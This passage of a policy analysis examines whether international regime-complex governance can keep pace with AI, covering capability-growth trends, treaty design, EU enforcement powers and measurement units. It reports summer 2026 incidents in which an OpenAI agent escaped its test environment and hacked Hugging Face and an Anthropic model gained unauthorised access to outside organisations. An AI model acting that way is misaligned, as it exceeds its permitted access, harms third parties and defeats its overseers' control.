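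In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

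A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a negotiation of T months. The 1947 round took 8 months, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the quantity would double about 2.2 times, growing by a factor of 4.7. The table shows the same calculation for two longer negotiations, and for all three with the slowest of METR's doubling times, about 6.5 months.

| Negotiation | Length | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 6.5 months |
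|---|---|---|---|
| GATT round, 1947 | 8 months | 4.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Kyoto Protocol, talks only | 36 months | about 1,000 times | about 48 times |
| Uruguay Round | 91 months | about 41 million times | about 17,000 times |

If the horizon started at a 40-hour week and grew at the faster rate, it would reach between four and five weeks of work after eight months, about 20 working years after three years, and about 800,000 working years after 91 months. The last figure is not a forecast, because nobody could time a person on a task that long.

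Small errors in the doubling time also compound over long periods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That is reassuring over eight months, where a 10% error either way gives a growth factor between 4.1 and 5.5, but over 91 months the same error gives a factor anywhere from 8 million to 285 million. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

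Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have made progress look faster than it was while models were passing through that range. Recent growth is less affected, because the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular for longer tasks.

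The more serious objection is that progress on tidy test tasks overstates progress on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the chart implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures did, and 41 times as long as Google's did.

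A constant gap would not change the sum, because a horizon that is always one fortieth as long doubles just as often. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a different rate, but they are a good reason not to apply a doubling time of 3.6 months to every kind of work.

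The eight-month figure is therefore fairly reliable for the kind of task METR tests, while the three-year figure is a rough guide at best. Even at the slower rate, negotiators in their third year would be discussing systems very different from those they began with. The EU faced a similar problem with the AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add them.

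### Whether the pace is itself changing

These calculations assume a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could keep falling. Each halving would square the growth factor over any given period, so a single halving would raise the growth over eight months from a factor of 4.7 to about 22.

The evidence on this is mixed. Google's October 2026 *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating some components, but people remained involved. The technology site Decrypt reported that month that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

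On 29 November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less reserved. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that he told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. He did not claim that the process runs without people.

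The two accounts are compatible. AI could be doing much of the research while progress stays on trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Three of the four Gemini 4 models also came out after the October report. The written assessment is better evidence of whether the overall rate of progress has changed, since a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

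By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that when METR examined Anthropic's research with unusual access in October 2026, it found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. A cautious institution would plan for the current rate of progress and prepare for a faster one.

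### Whether society changes more slowly than the models

Institutions mostly govern what people do with AI, and that may change more slowly than what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI affects society mainly through adoption, which will probably take decades because organisations and habits are slow to change. If they are right, regulators have more time than the table implies.

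Some of the evidence on performance supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR has also added tasks that call for judgement, including one that required models to design tests METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that none of the results was good enough to use, although one recent model scored slightly above the bar on METR's scale, while every model from a year earlier had scored clearly below it.

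The argument that slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt is strongest for schools, hospitals and most workplaces, where a new model changes little until people reorganise their work around it. It is much weaker for the companies that build the models, because they can use a new one for their own research before anyone else has it. Slow adoption also does not prevent one skilled person from misusing a model on the day of its release. Institutions therefore have more time to adapt to ordinary uses of AI than to the dangers that most worry critics of the regime complex.

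### A treaty that changes without new ratification

Binding rules can change quickly if the treaty provides for it. Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can adjust the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers without national ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

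The parties soon used this power. The 1987 text required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

The parties can quickly change the treaty's limits on chemicals it already covers, but adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment that states must ratify. They decided in October 2016 to control hydrofluorocarbons, and the amendment entered into force in January 2019.

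An AI treaty could copy the quick procedure for adjusting existing limits. If it limited training compute, for example, the parties could change the limit every year. Similarly, the European Commission can change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation. But AI keeps producing new subjects for regulation, as the Act's drafters discovered, and an adjustment procedure would not help with a danger the treaty did not mention.

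The procedure also worked under favourable conditions. The parties had a list of chemicals to count, expert panels that advised them at least every four years, and substitutes that became cheaper as firms developed them. They agreed on the direction of change and have in practice made adjustments by consensus. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, and if adjustments required consensus instead, either country could block them.

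This complicates Finding 2. Keohane and Victor credit adaptability to loose links among many institutions, yet the best example of fast, binding change comes from a strong decision rule inside one treaty. The ozone treaty's narrow subject probably helped, since states will delegate more power over a list of chemicals than over the whole economy. The ozone case is therefore good evidence for keeping institutions narrow, but offers little support for linking them loosely.

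### Scientific advice once a year

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the clearest example so far of an institution adapting to AI's pace. Its forty experts first met on 3 March 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), they released a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel will report every year and can publish shorter briefs in between. By contrast, an assessment cycle takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three years at its counterpart for biodiversity, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

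Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, wrote that article, and he explains the benefits of the longer cycles. Governments help choose the questions the IPCC examines, review its drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts keep control of the evidence. Successive reviews catch errors, and a government that has approved a summary will find it harder to dismiss later. The approval sessions have become more difficult as climate change has become more political.

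Governments have no such role in the AI panel. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The resolution that created the panel did not even specify how it should settle its rules of procedure. This independence saves time, but governments may feel less bound by what the panel finds. The panel's short briefs also go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

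The panel took longer to set up than to report. Governments agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, more than 17 months before its first meeting. Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold between reports, but it would grow about a millionfold over a six-year IPCC cycle.

Measurement adds further delay to assessment. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. In May 2026 it warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short, and it did not publish results from longer tasks until November. In between, a panel that relied on this measure would have had trouble describing the strongest models. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in July that AI was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, and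 the panel warned that clear evidence might arrive too late to act on.

### Which institutions keep pace

Bodies that assess AI can roughly keep up if they report at least once a year, publish updates in between, and have access to recent tests. Informal clubs can be about as quick. Cihon and colleagues think decentralised efforts may respond faster when they rely on informal institutions with a few like-minded members. The G7, a fair example, began its Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a code of conduct for developers that October, but the framework for companies to report on how they follow the code didn't come until February 2025. The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. That five-year gap suggests that members won't necessarily change a text quickly just because they can, though such broad principles also need fewer changes.

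Technical standards can be slow to develop, although they are often grouped with the fast institutions. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, which is as long as the Kyoto talks took. European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the standards that support the AI Act. Standards keep pace when they describe a process, such as how a company should investigate an accident, because the process can stay the same as models improve. A standard that specifies which test a model must pass will need much more frequent revision. Government testing institutes are better placed to do that work because they can change their methods between one model and the next.

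Treaties that need ratification generally don't keep pace with changes in AI capabilities. Cihon and colleagues list scheduled renegotiation, expiry clauses and rules framed as principles as partial remedies. They attribute the success of such remedies partly to decentralisation and partly to how particular agreements were designed. None of these remedies makes states trust each other sooner. C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* says that international regimes usually grow broader and deeper as their members gain confidence in one another, and warns that nothing guarantees this will happen in time for climate. An AI treaty would have to rely on the same slow process and would have less time for it.

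The claim that regime complexes adapt over time is only partly true for AI, and the parts that adapt fastest are mostly not binding. A yearly report can inform governments and a voluntary code can guide companies, but governments and companies can ignore them.

The trial and error that Keohane and Victor had in mind also takes longer than revising a text. A fair trial of a safety rule might take two years, during which the horizon would grow about a hundredfold at the current rate. By the time governments knew how well the rule had worked, hardly anyone would still be using the models it had been tried on.

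## Whether agreements among states can bind private AI developers

Even if states could revise an AI agreement every month, its rules would still have to bind the companies that train the models. International agreements rarely bind companies directly. They place duties on states, and each state passes laws that apply to the firms on its territory.

Under the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to cap how much of each chemical a country could produce and consume. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency converted the American cap into allowances and gave each of the country's five producers a share based on its output in 1986. A company that exceeded its allowance broke American law rather than the treaty.

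Research on regime complexes mostly takes for granted that states will apply their agreements to private companies through domestic law. Keohane and Victor explain international institutions by what powerful states want, and treat companies mainly as an influence on those preferences. Klein and Patrick, in their Carnegie Endowment paper, expect governments to hold private actors in their jurisdictions accountable, but call for backstops where governments are "unable or unwilling" to regulate. With AI, a government may be unable to regulate a capability because it does not know that a developer has it, or it may know and be unwilling to intervene.

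### Who builds the most advanced models

Companies build nearly all notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 from 2025, of which companies working alone produced 87 and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, so the count is not exhaustive, but only a large error would change this pattern. In 2014, universities released most of the leading models, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*.

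The companies also have far more money than the bodies that oversee them. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, chips and other infrastructure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is not far below annual US defence spending of roughly $1 trillion. Chatham House puts the EU's budget for implementing and enforcing its AI Act at €1 billion. A regulator needs much less money than the companies because it does not have to build data centres, but it must still pay for computing power to run tests and for staff whom the companies also want to hire.

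Outsiders are also learning less about the models. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Companies also withhold some capabilities from the public. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability and at first limited its strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A careful developer should restrict access in this way, but outsiders then can't reliably judge from the products on sale what capabilities exist.

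### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

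Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the US government about the encryption flaws their models found and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Three days earlier, federal agencies had issued a warning that attributed the discoveries to "American SI companies" (SI is the agencies' abbreviation for superintelligence), according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies as coordinating to calm fears about encryption.

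The US government learned what these models had found because two companies reported it, and in their statement the companies cite no law that required them to. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are not publishing the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long they waited. They mention no other government in the statement. If a treaty had required states to tell one another about such capabilities, the United States could have complied only after the companies had come forward.

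Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use, which is a sensible reason for publishing them and withholding the later ones. In both cases, though, the company judged what was safe to publish, with advice from one government in December.

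This case is fairly easy, though, because the companies and the government both wanted people to move to safer encryption before attackers caught up. Security researchers also often keep a flaw quiet until others have had time to fix it. A harder test would be a finding that gave the government grounds to block a profitable release, because the company would lose by reporting it.

### Whether governments want to restrain their developers

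Knowing more would not help if governments preferred not to act. Chatham House reports that the US administration has tried to shield the industry from regulation, and that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models. It adds that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, to a reported $175 million.

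Governments also have reasons for caution that don't depend on lobbying. On 30 October 2026, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the economist Aleksandar Tomic, who warned that trouble at the largest technology companies would spread to the rest of the market. Any government considering a limit on training would have to weigh that risk.

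Just Security calls it a tragedy that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. That describes governments better than some of the companies today. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links the September calls for a slower pace by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other chief executives to incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments. A company might well accept a limit that also bound its rivals, and an agreement among states could offer one. However, calling for restraint in general is easy for a company, and the same company may fight the first rule that affects its own products.

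### What fossil fuel producers show

Climate negotiators faced concentrated industries too. The Carbon Majors project traces emissions to the companies and states that produced the coal, oil, gas and cement. In 2014 its founder, Richard Heede, attributed 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. A 2025 update linked 36 producers to about half of fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2023. These totals include emissions from fuel that the producers' customers burned.

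Many of these producers are not private. Of the 90 that Heede studied, only 50 were investor-owned, and they accounted for about a third of the emissions he traced. The rest were state companies or governments that ran the industry themselves. Saudi Arabia, for example, has its own reasons to protect Saudi Aramco, even without lobbying. Climate agreements have therefore already had to deal with governments unwilling to restrain their producers, and in this respect climate may be a harder case than AI.

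Companies also held private knowledge about climate change. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported that 63% to 83% of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's scientists between 1977 and 2003 had proved accurate, although the company had publicly cast doubt on climate science. But governments did not depend on Exxon for those projections, because university and government scientists were making similar ones, and anyone with the right instruments could measure carbon dioxide in the air. Governments have no equivalent independent source of information about an unreleased AI model.

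### How CFC producers came to accept limits

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a closer parallel to AI because a few chemical companies made them. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of the world's supply. American producers resisted regulation for a decade after scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. DuPont wound down its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely.

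By 1986 a lawsuit from an environmental group had pushed the US government towards new domestic limits on CFCs. That September an industry alliance that included DuPont said it would support an international limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. American firms preferred a treaty to domestic rules that would bind them but not their European competitors. DuPont also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

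In early March 1988, almost six months after states adopted the Montreal Protocol, DuPont still did not want to stop making CFCs and told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would end production. The producers' support made the treaty easier to agree on and strengthen, but that support followed a credible threat of domestic law.

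The ozone regime also drew on companies' knowledge. From 1989, its parties relied on panels of technical experts, many from industry, to judge where substitutes could replace ozone-depleting chemicals. Firms that used CFCs had good reason to share their experience, since they all had to replace the same chemicals. AI developers have less reason to share what they know, because their research gives them an advantage over one another.

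Some firms violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising since about 2012, although states were reporting almost no production. Other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. A state can therefore fail to detect or stop what firms on its territory are making, even under what is often called the most successful environmental treaty. Outsiders discovered this violation because they could measure the gas in the atmosphere. They can also see a large data centre from space and estimate its power use, but they can't learn from this what the models inside can do.

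### Whether having few firms makes control easier

Some regulatory tasks are easier when there are few firms. The US Environmental Protection Agency had to set allowances for only five CFC producers, whereas a rule for CFC users would have had to cover every maker of refrigerators and spray cans. An AI regulator likewise knows which companies to approach.

But a small number of firms can also resist strongly. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones to defend a shared interest, because each member receives a large part of the benefit. A few dozen fossil fuel producers have proved very hard to restrain. CFC producers gave way more easily, mainly because they could sell substitutes to the same customers.

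AI developers are somewhere in between. If governments limited the capability of new models, a developer could keep selling the models it already had, so it would lose growth rather than its whole business. But investors have paid for that growth. Four of the five companies behind the $828 billion spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

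The number of firms a government must regulate can also rise quickly. Stanford HAI lists models that anyone may download, change and pass on as the second most common type of release in 2025. After such a release, a regulator can still find the original developer, but not everyone who has a copy. Having few firms helps a government that already wants to regulate, as long as those firms keep control of their models, but it does little to persuade a government that doesn't want to.

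### Private rules and the choice of forum

If states cannot or will not bind developers, private rules might partly substitute for state regulation. Jessica Green and Graeme Auld argued in 2017 that studies of regime complexes should include private authority, meaning rules that non-state bodies make and others adopt. In 2012 Kenneth Abbott mapped the many climate schemes run by companies, campaign groups and local governments, and suggested that international organisations support and steer them, which he and others call "orchestration". Orchestration relies on volunteers who already share the organisation's goals, so it can spread good practice among willing developers but cannot compel reluctant ones.

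Private rules also work better when someone other than the regulated firm applies them. A forest certifier, for instance, is separate from the logging company, and shops can refuse timber without the certifier's label. AI developers write many of their own safety rules and decide whether they comply. OpenAI, for example, assessed Astra's cyber abilities itself and chose who could use them.

Companies, like states, choose among forums. In July 2023 seven AI companies agreed with the White House on voluntary safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, while Meta refused (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI labs themselves agree on limits to capability.

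A company that rejects a purely voluntary scheme has no obligations under it. Meta, however, remains subject to the AI Act despite refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, and Christoph notes that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. Forum shopping by companies therefore does less harm when binding law backs the voluntary option.

Few international bodies are backed by such law, and many exclude companies from membership. Just Security describes this exclusion as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an international AI agency, and notes that some companies use governments as a kind of proxy instead. Klein and Patrick would make companies formal members of some AI bodies. Their membership would bring in knowledge that governments lack, but it would also give developers a say over rules meant to restrain them.

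### What European law can reach

The clearest test of whether public authorities can compel developers is in Brussels. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Christoph describes three powers:

- Information: the office can demand technical documents and other evidence of compliance.
- Evaluation: it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to source code.
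- Measures: it can require a developer to reduce a risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request.

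These powers directly address regulators' lack of information. Before August, the EU's cybersecurity agency depended on Anthropic's offer of access to its Mythos model, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announces a secure channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. This gives regulators a source of information that does not depend on management being open with them.

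The first cases began with incidents in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission was assessing the replies, and it may open formal investigations that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

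The office is small for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The largest fines would be substantial but not ruinous. For Alphabet, 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion, about a twentieth of what the company may invest in 2026. Losing access to the European market would hurt a developer more, but European customers would also lose the product.

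The legal limits may matter more than the staffing. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Stanciuc reports a competing view that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers who doubt it are right, the Act would also not cover the stage at which Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses, since those models had not been released either.

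An international agreement whose duties began only when a company put a model on the market would not cover training or internal testing. To cover them, states would have to regulate and inspect these activities where they take place, which for most frontier developers is the United States or China.

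## Whether AI has a unit of measurement comparable to a tonne of CO2

Climate negotiators count emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). AI has no unit that works as well, and even inspectors with full access to every frontier developer would need to know what to measure. The lack of a comparable unit seems a strong reason to doubt that findings about climate pledges apply to AI.

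### What a common unit does

Because emissions have a common unit, the EU can set a cap in tonnes, Japan can compare its pledge with Canada's, one firm can buy a permit from another, and an auditor can check both firms. The unit also links institutions that have no authority over one another. The IPCC assesses the conversion factors, parties to the UN climate convention use them in national reports, the EU auctions permits by the tonne, and airlines offset their emissions by the tonne under a scheme run by the UN's civil aviation agency. A common unit doesn't guarantee that the reductions are real, since the doubtful Kyoto credits were also measured in tonnes.

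Tariff rates give trade a partial equivalent to the tonne of CO2. A tariff is a percentage of a product's price, so negotiators can compare cuts. But quotas and safety rules have no rate, and WTO members had to construct a measure for farm subsidies. It adds up the monetary value of support that distorts trade and leaves out payments that members agreed to treat as harmless.

In trade negotiations, each government only has to judge whether the other side's tariff cut is worth its own, and nobody adds the world's tariffs into a single total. Trade therefore needed only a way to compare commitments, while climate also needs a way to add them up.

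### How scientists and governments built the tonne

The CO2e of a set of emissions is the mass of each gas times its global warming potential (GWP), summed over all the gases:

CO2e = (mass of gas 1 × GWP of gas 1) + (mass of gas 2 × GWP of gas 2) + …

A gas's global warming potential (GWP) is the extra energy that one tonne of it traps over a chosen period, divided by what a tonne of carbon dioxide traps over the same period. The IPCC's sixth assessment report (2021) gives methane from fossil fuels a GWP of 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100 years. One tonne of this methane therefore counts as either 82.5 or 29.8 tonnes of CO2e, depending on the period chosen. The figure is lower over 100 years because most methane breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

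The period over which gases' warming effects are compared can decide whether a policy counts as progress. Suppose a country stops a leak of one tonne of methane but emits 50 more tonnes of carbon dioxide in doing so. Measured over 20 years, its emissions fall by 32.5 tonnes of CO2e, but measured over 100 years, they rise by 20.2 tonnes.

Scientific evidence does not determine which period is right for comparing the warming from different gases. Governments chose 100 years for the Kyoto Protocol and kept it for reports under the Paris Agreement, whereas New York State's 2019 climate law used 20 years. The conversion factors also change, as Kyoto's first round of targets counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of CO2 and Paris reports count it as 28. The current 100-year value for methane has an uncertainty of plus or minus 11.

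The tonne of CO2e is an artificial unit, so it is a weak objection that any unit for AI would be artificial too. The advantage of CO2e is that all the gases it covers affect the same thing, the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it loses. Scientists can therefore disagree about how much weight to give each gas and still agree that the gases' effects can be added together.

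### Training compute

Training compute is the nearest thing AI has to a physical unit. For most language models, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

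Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP may pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it and assess the dangers. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that much compute, but only 38% of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's main AI safety law begins to apply.

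The formula should count only the parameters a model uses on each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them per token. Counting all of them would put it at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the EU's threshold, while the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, well under it.

Compute is useful to regulators because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, a developer can calculate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and it is hard to get around. It also correlates with capability, because models trained with more compute generally predict text better, though the paper acknowledges that this correlation is the most disputed of compute's advantages. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, suitable for deciding which models deserve a closer look but not whether a model is acceptable.

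Three developments have weakened the link between compute and capability:

- Better algorithms: at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume in their treaty proposal, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about two years.
- Distillation: a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. In January 2025 DeepSeek passed on much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to six smaller models with about 800,000 training examples. The small models' own training took a tiny fraction of the compute that had gone into R1.
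- Compute at run time: a model can often solve harder problems if it works through more steps before answering. Each token it produces takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B would use as much compute in producing 47 trillion tokens as it did in training. A training threshold counts none of this.

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 warms the planet about as much as one emitted in 2021. If algorithms became three times as efficient in each of those five years, one computing operation in 2026 would achieve as much as 243 operations in 2021.

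In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Outsiders had assumed much more, as Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). A year earlier, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) had described 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard that regulators would raise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. Anthropic has instead been asking for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

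A forum user called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having exceeded 10²⁶. He also thought the danger depends on how much compute the most harmful capabilities need, which may still be a lot. Compute also matters because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments. Counting chips still gives governments a rough idea of who could be at the frontier, but the total compute used in one training run is now a poor guide to what the resulting model can do.

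### Scores for capability

The alternative is to measure what a model can do, but any single test stops distinguishing between models as their scores approach the maximum. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge published in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

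Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by "stitching" many tests onto one scale. They give each model a capability and each test a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

expected score = S[slope × (capability − difficulty)]

where S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. They then find the values that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

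The ECI ranks models well, but its zero is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, and ten points need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a step depends on the statistical assumptions. Scores also can't be added across models, so two models that each score 130 do not have a combined capability of 260.

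Measurement error would also make it hard to enforce a limit. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, has a 90% confidence interval from 133 to 138. That five-point range equals more than four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year. Different versions of the index can also disagree. Anthropic's version, which adds many private tests, puts OpenAI's o3 at 149, while Epoch AI's puts it at 147.

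METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work, but those hours can't be added across models either. Two models that can each do a one-hour task may not be able to do a two-hour task together. METR's evaluators also report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a simpler measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.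 They usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A lower value of either means better predictions.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, built on this idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, a wider proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman did not specify where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

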